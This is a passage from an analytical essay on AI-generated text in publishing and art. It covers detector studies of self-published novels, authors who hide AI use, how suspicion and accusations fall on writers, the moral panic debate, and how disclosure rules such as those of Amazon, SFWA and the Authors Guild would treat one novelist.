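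None of the 14,419 books, including those with no flagged text, told readers whether they contained AI text, so silence wasn't limited to AI users. The study therefore can't compare disclosed AI books with undisclosed ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that silence may give AI books a competitive advantage, but say they lack the data to show it.

The detector adds some uncertainty. It divides a book into passages, and the researchers counted every passage it did not label human-written, which can include text that AI only edited. Pangram measured a false positive rate of 0.04% in its own tests. If that rate applied independently to each passage, about 8% of human-written novels with 200 passages would have at least one wrong flag, so the middle row of the table may include some books written without AI. Chance errors are very unlikely to push a human-written novel over 25%, but an author's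 unusual style might. Some books with no flagged text may also come from authors who disguised their AI text well.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on more than 50,000 randomly chosen Amazon ebooks and found almost no AI text in those published up to 2022. The share containing some AI text was 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. The 2025 share is well above the 37% in Chakrabarty and colleagues' genre fiction sample, which left out books that hardly sold. Reimers and Waldfogel covered all kinds of ebooks and tested short previews.

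Releases grew over the same period. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of the Reimers and Waldfogel study, puts Amazon's new ebooks at about 120,000 a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 a month in late 2025. But the number of new books with an ISBN, the standard book identifier, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, probably because many self-published ebooks don't have one. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that their catalogue grew 38-fold in three years, but this is a running total that starts in January 2023, so it would have grown 13-fold even at a constant rate of publishing.

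Other authors may be earning less as a result. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, the early revenue of books with no flagged text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the group covering fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived latest and was used least. This is only a correlation, and genres differ in many ways. In the current version of their paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel find that established authors have published more since LLMs arrived and have kept up their output of books without AI. Both findings can be true if these authors are writing as many books without AI as before but earning less from each.

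Getting caught using AI doesn't seem very risky in this market. Few of the critical Amazon reviews that Dibia studied alleged AI authorship. Half of the critical reviews of the most accused book did, but its average rating was still good. The study covered non-fiction bestsellers, so genre fiction may differ. But a self-published author who gets caught has no publisher to cancel the contract and can start again under another name.

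### Three writers who talked about it

The South African romance writer Coral Hart has told journalists that she uses AI, but she conceals it from the people who buy her books. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she says that she writes the concept, characters and outline, and AI then drafts and edits the books. A human proofreader removes errors and "AI tells". Coral Hart is a pseudonym, and she sells the books under more than ten other pen names that hide her identity, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*. Entangled Text reports that she told the Guardian she advises authors who use AI not to disclose it.

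By the calculation above, her advice makes sense for someone in her position. The abuse and death threats she describes are aimed at Coral Hart, while her books, published under other names, continue to sell. Her claims of more than a million books sold and more than $1 million earned need some caution, however. A New York Times report from February 2026, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, gave sales of about 50,000 copies for more than 200 novels released in one year, though the two totals may cover different periods. Hart is also launching AI software for authors, so she has an interest in making AI writing look profitable.

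Luke Stoffel disclosed that he wrote his memoir with AI, and it won a 2026 award from the Independent Book Publishers Association, whose judges read the disclosure along with the book. But in Stoffel (2026), *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, an opinion piece for Fortune, he says that agents and publishers vanish as soon as he shows them how he works. He is dyslexic and couldn't afford an editor, so he used AI as a copy editor, beta reader and brainstorming partner.

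"When honesty costs more than hiding, you don't get less AI," he writes. His experience illustrates this but doesn't prove it, because agents turn down most books, he had no agent before he used AI, and he can't know what agents would have done if he had kept quiet. His case does show that how much disclosure hurts depends on who hears it, since the same admission did no harm with one set of judges.

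Steve Rosenbaum disclosed some AI use, but too vaguely to protect himself. He wrote in the acknowledgements of his book *The Future of Truth* that ChatGPT, Claude and other programs had helped him "refine and polish" his ideas. The New York Times then found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the book, and Rosenbaum admitted that he had accidentally included some.

WIRED's *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain How He Used AI* reports that Pangram rated 53% of the whole book as AI-generated and another 9% as likely AI-assisted. The magazine had published an excerpt, although it doesn't allow AI-written or AI-edited text. Rosenbaum declined to discuss the result. When a reporter asked whether he would paste in a chatbot's answer and then edit it, he said, "Probably." Asked whether he had done that in this book, he said he didn't remember. WIRED retracted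 the excerpt because it was still unsure how he had written it.

The false quotations exposed Rosenbaum before any published detector score did. The risk of being exposed this way is greater in non-fiction, where a reader can look up a quotation, than in a romance novel, where there is little to check. Rosenbaum also told the reporter about another author, who was terrified because she had used AI in a book due to her publisher in a month.

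### Stigma or money

Rosenbaum's account suggests that writers hide AI use because others treat it as shameful. A simpler explanation is that buyers want human work, and sellers who hide their AI use can charge for human work without doing it. If stigma is the cause, people should hide AI use from colleagues even when no customer cares, whereas if money is the cause, sellers should keep quiet even when no colleague could shame them.

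Interviews that the AI company Anthropic (2025) conducted using its own chatbot give some support to the idea that stigma keeps creators from disclosing their AI use. Of 125 creative professionals, 70% mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgement of their AI use. In a general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague criticised AI, and told nobody about their own working methods. Few office workers can charge extra for work done without AI, so most who hide their AI use are unlikely to be doing it for money.

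These percentages don't show how many people conceal AI use, because someone can worry about colleagues' opinions and still disclose it. Anthropic also recruited its participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, which may attract people who are comfortable with AI.

Hart's pen names support the financial explanation, because colleagues can't shame an author they can't identify, yet she still doesn't tell readers that she uses AI. Kickstarter's disclosure rule appears to have cost AI projects well over a third of their funding, so some sellers have money to lose by disclosing. In a YouGov poll, 56% of American adults wanted to be told about any AI contribution to a book, and another 19% wanted to be told if AI had helped with at least a tenth of it.

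But buyers don't always avoid labelled AI work. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it allowed labelled AI images. Many AI sellers entered and many other sellers left. Customers there may need a usable picture more than a human artist. In such a market, sellers have much less to gain from hiding their use of AI.

The two motives are also hard to separate. Stoffel thinks publishers avoid him because they fear an anti-AI public. If he is right, other people's disapproval costs him sales. A map artist interviewed by Anthropic didn't want "my brand and my business image" tied to the stigma of AI, a worry about both reputation and income.

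Many authors use AI only for minor tasks and have never been asked about it, so neither stigma nor money is needed to explain their silence. A University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists found that about a third used AI, mainly for tasks that weren't creative. Money is enough to explain the silence of people who release several AI-drafted novels a month under pen names. Stigma probably matters most to people who have colleagues and a reputation under their own name, but nobody has measured how much it increases concealment.

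Amazon already asks authors privately about AI-generated text. Researchers could learn part of the reason for authors' public silence by comparing those answers with detector results for the same books. If most authors tell Amazon the truth, they probably stay silent in public because they worry about readers and colleagues or have no place on the page to disclose AI use. If they mislead Amazon too, greater public acceptance would probably not be enough to make them open.

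## What demands for proof do to trust, membership and the work itself

Most authors who use AI don't tell their readers, so someone who opens an unlabelled novel can't be sure that a person wrote all of it. People ask for proof to remove that doubt, but whether it works depends on how the doubt spreads.

### The Replicant Effect

The *Replicant Effect* is a loss of trust that appears when readers see a mixture of human and AI text. Jakesch and colleagues found it in 2019 using Airbnb host profiles. According to the summary in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), readers trusted the hosts about equally whether all the profiles were supposedly written by AI or by people. When the set was mixed, trust in the profiles labeled as AI-written fell significantly.

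In that experiment, people trusted the labelled profiles less, which is a narrower effect than AI making people doubt everyone. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* uses the term more broadly, for the loss of trust in people merely suspected of using AI. That can include writers who have never used a chatbot.

Suspicion can fall on such writers quite easily, judging by the three experiments in that study. Participants judged press releases that supposedly came from marketing freelancers. People had written all 16 texts, but the researchers had made half of them wordier, for example by changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers". For each group of freelancers, participants judged between 35% and 42% of the texts to be probably or definitely AI-generated. The researchers had told them that the freelancers might have used AI, and acknowledge that this primed them to be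 suspicious. A headline about a cancelled novel may also make people in a bookshop more suspicious.

Proof could repair this kind of damage if it produced labels that readers believed. Going by the Airbnb result, readers would then distrust only the work labelled as AI, which is what most people who ask for proof want. The existing marks don't yet achieve this, since the best known rely on an author's promise. They can also make readers doubt books without a mark, and the technology essayist Westenberg, in *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic*, adds that debut and self-published authors are the least likely to know about certification or be able to afford it.

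At the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, one accusation led people to doubt other writers and a judge. After readers alleged that AI had written Jamir Nazir's winning story, they also questioned two other 2026 entries and the judge Sharma Taylor. The detector Pangram rated her published praise of Nazir's story "AI-assisted". The head of the Commonwealth Foundation said that people had begun to question previous winners too, according to Global Voices. The Foundation responded that, until a reliable test exists, it must operate on "the principle of trust".

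Supporters and opponents of checking can both cite this case. The Foundation had collected declarations but couldn't verify them, so a supporter would say that doubt spread because nobody could settle the first accusation. An opponent would say that a single Bluesky post got people inspecting everyone connected with the prize. An appeal to trust didn't satisfy critics such as Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the same regional prize in 2015 and was livid that the Foundation stood by Nazir.

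Publishers disagree about whether to scan submissions for AI. David Shelley, chief executive of Hachette Book Group, opposes it because detection software would create "a very different sort of atmosphere between authors and publishers", according to the trade site The New Publishing Standard. Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses such software, and Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, guesses that many other publishers use it without saying so. Not scanning spares authors the insult of being checked, but it leaves the scanning to outsiders, as happened with Hachette's own *Shy Girl*.

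Suspicion can reduce what the public knows about who made a work. Benn Jordan, who makes videos for YouTube, hired a comic-book illustrator for one of them in 2026, and commenters claimed that the drawings were AI. In *Not Everything is AI Art*, Jordan published stages of the work but gave only the illustrator's first name, Steve, because the claims might harm the illustrator's reputation. This protected Steve from accusers but also made it harder for potential clients to find him. Jordan conceded that he had unknowingly used a couple of licensed images that turned out to be AI, so his commenters were not always wrong.

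### Boundary work

*Boundary work* is how a group decides and shows who counts as a legitimate member. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term in 1983 for scientists' efforts to separate science from what they regarded as non-science. Writers and artists now do something similar with AI. In early 2024 a chapter of the Romance Writers of America planned a workshop called "From Meet-Bot to AI-Do", then removed it from its website after a backlash from authors, 404 Media reported. The critics objected to teaching romance writers to use AI, not to the quality or honesty of any particular book.

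An individual's disavowal serves the same purpose. A "No AI" badge shows other artists that its owner shares their objections, even if nobody can check the claim. This helps explain why some communities care about uses of AI that no reader could notice, such as a chatbot's outline that the novelist threw away, and why the r/Art moderator told Ben Moran to find another style.

There is a good argument for such a boundary. An illustrator who is alone in refusing AI will probably lose the job to a colleague who accepts it. If nearly everyone in a professional circle refuses, a client who wants that circle's work has to pay someone to draw it. Members can maintain the boundary only if they know who is keeping to it, and disavowals, though imperfect, give them some idea.

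In *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) objects that the wrong people face scrutiny over AI. Publishers can use it to draft marketing copy, write rejection letters and help edit manuscripts, she writes, while a writer whose prose resembles AI sets off a national conversation about ethics. She quotes Keith Riegert, the president of Stable Book Group, who advocates AI in publishing because "you use AI or you die at this point." Friedman agrees about the facts, reporting that every major publisher uses AI in its normal business.

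Publishers can reasonably set a stricter rule on AI use for an author's sentences than for their own rejection letters, because readers buy the sentences and never see the letters. That reasoning doesn't justify using AI in editing. If someone at the publisher runs a chapter through a chatbot, the sentences change, and the author who signed the declaration may not know.

### Who gets accused

The claim that Black and other non-white creators are accused of using AI more often than others rests mainly on a list of famous cases. In *Protect Writers*, Hirsch (2026) counts six scandals in eight months, and the accused were Black or brown in all of them. Courquet-Lesaulnier argues that people demand proof of human authorship when Black writers succeed. Luccioni and LaCroix write that accusations have disproportionately affected Black and non-white authors, citing press articles.

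Chance is unlikely to explain why all six accused writers were Black or brown. If a quarter of the writers prominent enough for a scandal were Black or brown, and accusations fell at random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 4,000. If half were, it would still be only 1 in 64. But the cases aren't independent, because one successful accusation encourages people to test similar work, and the total depends on which cases a journalist counts as scandals. The count also can't show why the pattern exists. The novelist Riley, who trained as an engineer, writes that "there's not enough here to say there is a trend", but she still warns Black authors, other authors of colour and women to expect a presumption of guilt.

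The press-release experiments include the comparison group needed to interpret a measured rate. In one of them, 334 Americans each read four texts, two under the names and photographs of Black men and two under those of White men. They suspected AI in 37.2% of the texts credited to Black freelancers and 40.2% of those credited to White freelancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each percentage is based on 668 judgements, so the margin of error for the gap is roughly five points either way. That makes a large bias against Black freelancers unlikely in this setting.

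The setting is very different from a literary scandal, though. The freelancers were unknown and wrote about company takeovers and product launches, whereas Courquet-Lesaulnier's complaint is about writers who have just succeeded. The experiment also measured only private suspicion, so it couldn't show whose suspected work people post about or which authors a publisher defends.

The news site Defender Network reports a finding by the organisation Common Sense Media that Black students were more than twice as likely to be falsely accused of using AI. The report is second-hand and concerns schools, where teachers know whose essay they are reading. It is a reason to look for the same pattern among editors, but it isn't evidence about them.

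#### Choosing whom to test

In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, Chakrabarty (2026) questions the claim that detection software is racist. He worked on the study of self-published novels described earlier, and he writes that it led to the "unmasking" of *Daggermouth*, by H.M. Wolfe, who is Black and denies using AI.

A detector that treats everyone alike can still expose one group more than another if accusers test that group more often. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 novelists, 10% of each group have published AI text, and a detector catches 90% of those who have. If accusers test 400 novelists from the first group and 100 from the second, they will expose 36 people in the first and 9 in the second. All 45 accusations would be correct, yet the first group would appear to cheat four times as often.

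de Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, argues that something like this happened to Thélyson Orélien. An anonymous account on X denounced his novel, which looked like a victory for integrity and for detection software, but in her view it served a far-right project. A bad motive doesn't make an accusation false, and the day after her article appeared Orélien's own publisher said that AI had played a part in the novel, according to Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026). But if she is right, other bestselling authors may have escaped a test only because nobody had a political reason to run one.

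#### The Caribbean and writers in a second language

Writers can also attract suspicion because of the kind of prose they write. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argues that a model asked for literary fiction set in the Caribbean produces what such fiction usually contains, such as heavy landscape, hard labour and endured poverty. Prize juries have long rewarded the same elements. On her account, a writer who learned what juries like would sound like a model trained on the same books.

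The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fit the people who complained about Nazir's story. Two of the story's harshest critics were Caribbean novelists. Hosein said that none of its metaphors served the characters, and the Jamaican Booker Prize winner Marlon James mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". They were defending a standard for their own region's writing, which is a more familiar kind of literary boundary work.

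Whoever is right about the story, Nazir would find it unusually difficult to prove that he wrote it himself. He told the Observer that he cannot type for long because of chronic health conditions, so he dictates his work and edits very little by keyboard. The recording software that other novelists could use to defend themselves would therefore show almost nothing for him.

Global Voices also lists second-language writers among those whose style overlaps with AI. Whether detection software is biased against them depends on the product, as described earlier. The closest test of bias among human readers is the press-release experiment with East Asian names. Participants suspected AI in 42.0% of the texts with East Asian names and 35.1% of the others. The gap was statistically significant, but not after the researchers accounted for the style of the texts. All the texts were in native-sounding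 English, so the experiment tested prejudice about names and can't show how people react to second-language prose.

#### New creators

Luccioni and LaCroix say that newcomers run a higher risk because they haven't yet developed a recognisable style. The artist Liu, who follows the Chinese disputes, has the impression that the accused are typically skilled, and mostly mid-level illustrators or people on the rise. Neither source gives figures. Both could be right if rising artists have enough of an audience to attract an accusation, while newcomers find one harder to answer. Unlike a novelist who was publishing before 2022, a debut novelist has no old books in the same style to point to.

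| Group | Cases and testimony | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black writers | Hirsch's six scandals; Courquet-Lesaulnier | Suspected of AI in 37.2% of texts, against 40.2% for White names |
| Black students | Not examined here | More than twice as likely to be falsely accused, as Defender Network reports |
| People with East Asian names | Not examined here | 42.0%, against 35.1%; not significant once style is accounted for |
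| Second-language writers | Global Voices | Severe errors in some free detectors, no sign of bias in two commercial ones |
| New creators | Luccioni and LaCroix; Westenberg | None given |
| Men | Not examined here | 42.2%, against 35.3% for women |

*The percentages come from the press-release experiments, in which people had written every text.*

The result in the last row contradicts the usual expectation, but the researchers had predicted it, reasoning that people associate men with technology. The difference came almost entirely from the wordier texts, so men seem to be penalized more for sounding like a chatbot.

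### Changing the work to avoid suspicion

Some creators respond by changing what they make. *The uncomfortable tension caused by AI in artistic non-realism*, an article in the Illinois Institute of Technology student newspaper TechNews, describes an artist who drew surreal pictures about mental illness. The pictures made sense at first glance, but a closer look showed broken patterns, limbs that bent the wrong way and misspelled signs. The artist had worked this way since before image generators were common. After people began to see these features as signs of AI, the artist gave up much of the style to avoid endless accusations.

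The architecture student who wrote the article had a similar experience. People labelled the student's parametric designs as AI. In parametric modelling, a designer sets rules and software calculates the shape. The student removed some examples from their portfolio and now uses the method less. Friends on the same course have more or less abandoned experimental rendering styles.

Writers worry about a different set of features. Nazir's critics counted the dashes in his story, which has about 28 in 3,385 words, or one every 120 words. They also objected to sentences that say what something is not before saying what it is. The author Amy Webb said on a podcast that she now has to convince people that her run-on sentences are simply how she writes. Even Chakrabarty interrupts his post to ask whether he has just used one of the suspicious constructions. The Authors Guild reports that some authors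 have changed their style to avoid sounding at all like AI, though it doesn't say how many.

Pressure to prove human authorship can lead students to make mistakes on purpose. A secondary school student in Trinidad told a friend of a Global Voices writer that her school limits how much of an assignment a checker may flag. She said a perfect paper exceeds the limit, so she adds errors and loses marks for them. In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, an academic warns that journals are creating a similar incentive to write worse, or even to use AI to make a polished article rougher.

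The pressure therefore pushes writers and illustrators in opposite directions. Cautious writers leave their prose rough because readers associate AI with polish, while cautious illustrators draw everything correctly because viewers associate AI with broken anatomy and nonsensical backgrounds. In both cases the safest approach is to do what recent models did badly, which changes with every new model.

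Some artists stop showing their work altogether. Liu knows of illustrators who did so after proving their innocence. It is difficult to tell how much work is no longer being made and how much is only being kept private, because outsiders see nothing in either case.

These accounts are credible but few, and they come from the people the accusations hurt. Most of the artists TechNews consulted weren't seriously worried, and several professionals said a skilled illustrator can switch between many styles. That is true of someone who illustrates to order, but it is less help to an artist for whom the broken lines were the subject of the picture.

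#### What the norm protects

The norm against AI also keeps some work in existence. Bards and Sages, a small publisher, had been running for 22 years when a flood of AI submissions became the "final straw", as 404 Media reported in 2024. "They don't respect the written word," its founder said of the people who use AI. An editor who has to read hundreds of generated stories has less time for the one story a slow writer sends in, and if the publisher closes, that writer has one fewer place to sell work. A rule against AI submissions can't stop people from sending them, but it lets an editor reject them without arguing about quality.

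An illustrator who needs three days for a picture can't compete on price with someone who needs three minutes. The norm lets her charge for the three days, provided that clients believe her. When the online image marketplace described earlier began to admit labelled AI images, many of its other sellers left. Some of them may have been weaker sellers, but defenders of the norm would predict this exit.

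Whether the norm helps or harms depends on how a forum applies it. If a forum asks how a picture was made and accepts a layer file as an answer, a surrealist can keep drawing distorted limbs. If it asks only whether the picture looks generated, it punishes people who work in any style that models have learned to imitate, including styles that take time and skill. Accusations probably rely on appearance alone so often because a stranger can judge it in a few seconds, while checking how a picture was made takes patience and the right software.

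### The moral panic argument

Luccioni and LaCroix describe public anger about AI as a *moral panic*, a term they take from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn it as a threat to society's values, and experts offer explanations. Institutions then respond with punishment or surveillance, which often remains after the panic has passed. The outrage is far out of proportion to the harm and targets a "folk devil", usually a marginal group. Uniting against this group strengthens people's sense of "us" and distracts them from the deeper causes of their anxiety.

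Their argument is about AI in general, and artists are a small part of it. They think this panic is unusual because the heads of AI companies help to spread it, and their warnings that a product could end civilisation also advertise its power. They add that "AI" covers so many things that anger at all of it at once draws attention away from particular companies and their decisions. On literature, they write of "witch hunts from armchair detectives".

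Cohen's original model fits the creative disputes better than their revision of it, because the folk devil in these disputes is a person. *Shy Girl* went through most of the model's stages. A Reddit thread grew, a YouTube video calling the book "AI slop" reached 1.2 million views, the founder of a detection company supplied a test, and the publisher cancelled the book. The disputes have also produced measures that outlast the alarm. The Caine Prize, for example, announced its new declarations after it had cleared its own winner.

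But the response to a real fraud would go through the same stages. People would be angry, experts would test the evidence and institutions would write new rules. A panic differs from a justified reaction in being out of proportion, and the two sides count different things when they judge proportion.

Westenberg compares individual cases, arguing that a false accusation can end someone's career and damage their mental health, while an AI-assisted book that nobody exposes is "a book sitting on a shelf." Defenders of the norm focus on cumulative harm. One generated story in an editor's inbox is trivial, but a thousand may close the magazine. The falling revenue of self-published novels without AI text, described earlier, is only a correlation, but it is enough reason not to dismiss the harm as imaginary.

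Even if the harm is large, the accusations may be targeting the wrong people. Most of the generated books on Amazon come from authors few readers have heard of, some of whom use ten pen names. An author like Mia Ballard, who has a publisher and a reputation to lose, is much easier to punish. Westenberg says that destroying individual careers on speculation doesn't reduce the flood and only "gives you someone to punish". A defender of the norm could reply that it would always work best among authors with reputations, and that their buyers care most about who wrote the book.

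Westenberg also points to Alexandre Dumas, who had about 73 collaborators at his peak and published under his own name novels that Auguste Maquet had drafted. The example works well against the idea that a novel must come from one mind, but it is weaker against other objections to AI. Maquet earned his living as a writer, and when he thought Dumas had treated him unfairly, he sued and won a settlement. Writers whose books trained a model have had no part in what it writes, and most did not agree to the training.

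#### Two replies

The comparison with witch hunts fails in one respect, because some people do secretly use AI, whereas there were no witches. The Daily Dot's *Authors slammed after AI prompts show up in published books* reports that readers found a chatbot's replies in the published novels of three independent authors. Two responded, and one confirmed using AI, though only for "minor edits". Two artists were right about the cover of Ilona Andrews's novel, and some of Jordan's commenters were right about his licensed images. Liu, who uses the phrase "witch-hunt" herself, says the Chinese disputes have identified quite a few impostors.

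These cases show that some suspicions are justified, but not how many. A practice that catches many impostors may still accuse many innocent people, as Liu says it has. Most accusations also lack evidence like the chatbot replies found in the novels. But Westenberg overstates the uncertainty by saying that nobody can ever reach a verdict beyond reasonable doubt. A pasted reply comes close to settling whether a model was involved, and the best detectors are far better than the classifier Westenberg cites, which OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

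Friedman replies that the panic writers express online bears little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishing houses. Writers most often ask her how to avoid a false accusation, how to prove they wrote their own work, and how to stop agents and editors from using AI on it. She has no simple answers. But she has covered the business for years and can see the ordinary submissions that never make the news, so she is a better guide to normal practice than a list of scandals.

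Her article appeared in September 2026, after Jerry Falade had lost his deal and before Boréal dropped Orélien. Such cases may still be rare among many thousands of contracts. If they are, the fear could be doing more damage than the accusations, since authors are flattening their style or hoarding drafts to guard against something that will probably never happen to them. Still, the fear is reasonable. Friedman says that anyone with access to a manuscript can paste it into an AI tool without telling the author, and a writer has no way of knowing who has run a test or what it returned.

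### Testing what a ban does

Testimony can't show that demands for proof caused any of these changes. An artist may drop surrealism because tastes moved on. A forum may turn bitter because AI pictures arrived, and might have turned more bitter without a ban. The before-and-after studies of Kickstarter's disclosure rule and the image marketplace, described earlier, compare what happened with what would probably have happened anyway. But they measured funding, images and sellers, not whether members trusted one another more, how often they accused one another or what they stopped making.

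A study of those effects could follow several dozen art forums and writing contests, some that banned AI on different dates and some that never did. For each one, researchers would record how many newcomers post every month, how many accusations appear per 1,000 posts, and how many of the accused are still posting six months later. They could also use software to measure how much the pictures or stories differ from one another, since the range of styles would narrow if the surrealist's experience were widespread.

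Communities that ban AI may already be in more trouble than those that don't, so comparing the two could make bans look harmful even if they aren't. Close member votes would allow a fairer comparison. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Poetry Association adopted its ban after a member vote, and other groups vote too. A group where a ban passed with 51% should closely resemble one where it failed with 49%, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the ban. If there are too few close votes to study, a large platform could randomly assign the rule to some of its sections.

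The researchers would also need to know who had really used AI. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a rise in accusations after a ban meant that members were catching more artists who used AI or accusing more who hadn't. Independent reviewers could examine the working files of a random sample of accused and unaccused artists, without knowing who had been accused. Some artists would refuse, and they would probably differ from those who agreed.

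A separate experiment is needed to test whether some writers are accused of using AI more often than others. Researchers could publish the same few stories under different names and photographs, describe some of the writers as recent prizewinners, and let readers comment without mentioning AI to them. They could then count who raises the subject unprompted, and about whom. This would be much closer to what happened to Falade and Nazir than the press-release experiments, which asked people directly whether they suspected AI use.

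## Rules for disclosure and for handling accusations

The same small use of AI can disqualify a book under one set of rules and not matter under another. Some organisers ban AI altogether, while others ban AI-generated material but allow AI assistance. Some platforms collect private reports of AI use, some show buyers a label, and many publishers have no written rule.

### One novelist under five rules

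Suppose the novelist who looked up canal locks writes an 80,000-word book with less help than before. She asks a chatbot about locks, runs a grammar checker, and keeps a model's rewrite of one stiff paragraph. The rewrite is 120 words, or 0.15% of the book.

| Rule | Where it leaves her | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | The paragraph rules her out | That no model took part, which she can only promise |
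| Limit on AI-generated text | Her book is eligible | That there is no more such text than she says |
| Private report to the platform | Her book goes on sale, probably with nothing to report | Nothing, unless the platform asks |
| Public label | Her book goes on sale with a label | Nothing, since the label is itself an admission |
| No rule | Her book is accepted until someone objects | Whatever her editor or agent then asks for |

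SFWA's Nebula rules are a total ban of this kind. APS Press, the publishing arm of the American Philosophical Society, defines AI use even more broadly. It refuses work whose arguments or style generative AI has affected, and it counts using AI to compare, analyse or summarise material. A scholar who relied on a chatbot's summary of canal engineering might break the rule even if her text contained no generated words. Only she could know whether the summary had changed her argument, so the press depends on her to disclose it.

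Jane Friedman writes in *IMHO Writing Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI* that institutions that ban AI from their contests are unlikely to run detection software. She expects ordinary, decent writers to ignore a ban that nobody enforces.

The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* instead limit the amount of AI-generated text. The clause on authors requires them to tell the publisher about any AI-generated text in the manuscript, and limits it to either a "de minimis" amount (too little to matter) or 5%, whichever the parties choose. For this novel, 5% would be 4,000 words, enough for a whole chapter. The novelist would report her paragraph and stay far below the limit. The clause doesn't specify how to measure the percentage, which would matter a great deal to an author whose detector score was 6%.

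The Guild also wants clauses that bar publishers from using AI to edit a manuscript substantially and from uploading it to consumer chatbots without the author's permission. These terms address the risk that someone else may put generated sentences into the book, which a declaration signed only by the author does not cover.

Amazon requires self-publishing authors to report AI use privately if the AI wrote the text first. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* quotes the terms, under which authors must report text that an AI tool created, even after substantial editing, but need not report using AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" text they wrote themselves. The novelist wrote her paragraph before the model improved it, so she has nothing to report. If the model had drafted the paragraph and she had rewritten nearly every word, she would have to report it,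 even though the printed version might contain less of the model's wording. The Guild advises authors who generate text to rewrite it in their own voice, which is good advice about style, but they would still have to report the text.

Public labels are more common for images and games than for books. According to LeeYouk, TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated or meaningfully altered material, while Meta combines user declarations with technical signals in the file. Steam's rule is probably the nearest model for novels. It covers generated content that ships with a game, but not tools used only in development. A bookshop that copied it would presumably ignore the novelist's AI-assisted research but label her book for the generated paragraph, because that paragraph reaches readers.

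The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing’s AI problem leave authors* (2026) found that most large publishers have no clear-cut rules on AI and mostly trust writers to be open. Smaller houses may do much the same. Alana Wilcox, editorial director of Coach House Books in Toronto, told McGrath (*Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren’t AI-generated*, 2026) that the company asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material because detection tools aren't reliable.

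The absence of a rule may be the riskiest case for the novelist, though it looks like the easiest. She can't know whether her editor would think a rewritten paragraph worth mentioning. If she says nothing and the subject comes up later, she will have to explain the paragraph and why she didn't mention it, and her publisher can decide afterwards what it expected of her.

### What readers and writers think needs disclosing

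A rule is easier to follow when the people it covers would have drawn the line in roughly the same place. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested where people draw it. Their 727 participants judged invented situations, some from the reader's position and some from the writer's, and said whether the writer needed to disclose using AI. The texts served one of three purposes: letting someone evaluate the writer, teaching something, or entertaining. The situations also varied in four features of the writing process:

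- *replaceability*, or how far the writer could have produced the same thing without AI
- *effortfulness*, or how much work the writer put in
- *intentionality*, or how deliberately the writer steered the model
- *directness*, or how much of the model's text went straight into the finished piece

Readers thought disclosure necessary more often than writers did. Neither the purpose of the text nor the writer's effort made a significant difference overall. But people saw more need for disclosure when the writer could not have done the work without AI, when the model led the writing, and when the writer kept much of the model's text unchanged.

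Most of the novelist's AI use would rank low on this scale. She could have learned about locks in a library, and she decided what the paragraph should say. The paragraph went straight into the book, but it is only one paragraph. The study found no effect of effort, which is surprising given how often critics of AI complain about laziness. A form that asked how many hours an author had spent would apparently not give readers the information they want. The study also does not support exempting fiction on the grounds that it is only entertainment.

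When writers let the model lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, but people judging as writers saw less. A voluntary system would therefore work worst where readers most want the information. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier work on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people are less likely to acknowledge help from AI than the same help from a person.

The participants were judging imaginary writers and had no contract or readership to lose. Real authors probably see even less need to disclose, since disclosure usually harms them in some way. The gap between readers and writers on disclosure is therefore more likely to be larger than smaller in practice.

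### Labels that work like credits

A bare "made with AI" label doesn't distinguish the novelist's paragraph from a whole generated book. LeeYouk interviewed two creators and four viewers about this problem. One creator had used image software to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, but never disclosed it, because it seemed a minor adjustment and an AI label might make viewers assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. The other creator described an animator who faced a backlash despite using AI only to calibrate colour, and thought the label had overshadowed the rest of the animator's work.

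LeeYouk then built a mock social media feed with labels closer to film credits. Creators can record which technique they used, for what purpose and on which part of the image, and can attach source pictures and the prompt log. Viewers can inspect these records alongside an AI detector's result, see how the creator has disclosed in the past, and choose to blur the generated areas. Fifteen creators tried it by posting images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers assessed posts with different disclosures. The creators said the credits helped them explain their decisions precisely. The viewers became more aware of partial edits, but they did not reliably trust what a picture showed even when they approved of its disclosure.

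That last finding is less of a problem for a novel, which doesn't claim to document a war. But the study was small and can't show whether creators would keep filling in detailed records for ordinary posts. There are reasons to doubt they would. One creator interviewed regarded prompts as proprietary creative work and would not want to publish them. LeeYouk also cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures in news articles led readers to check sources more but lowered their trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail.

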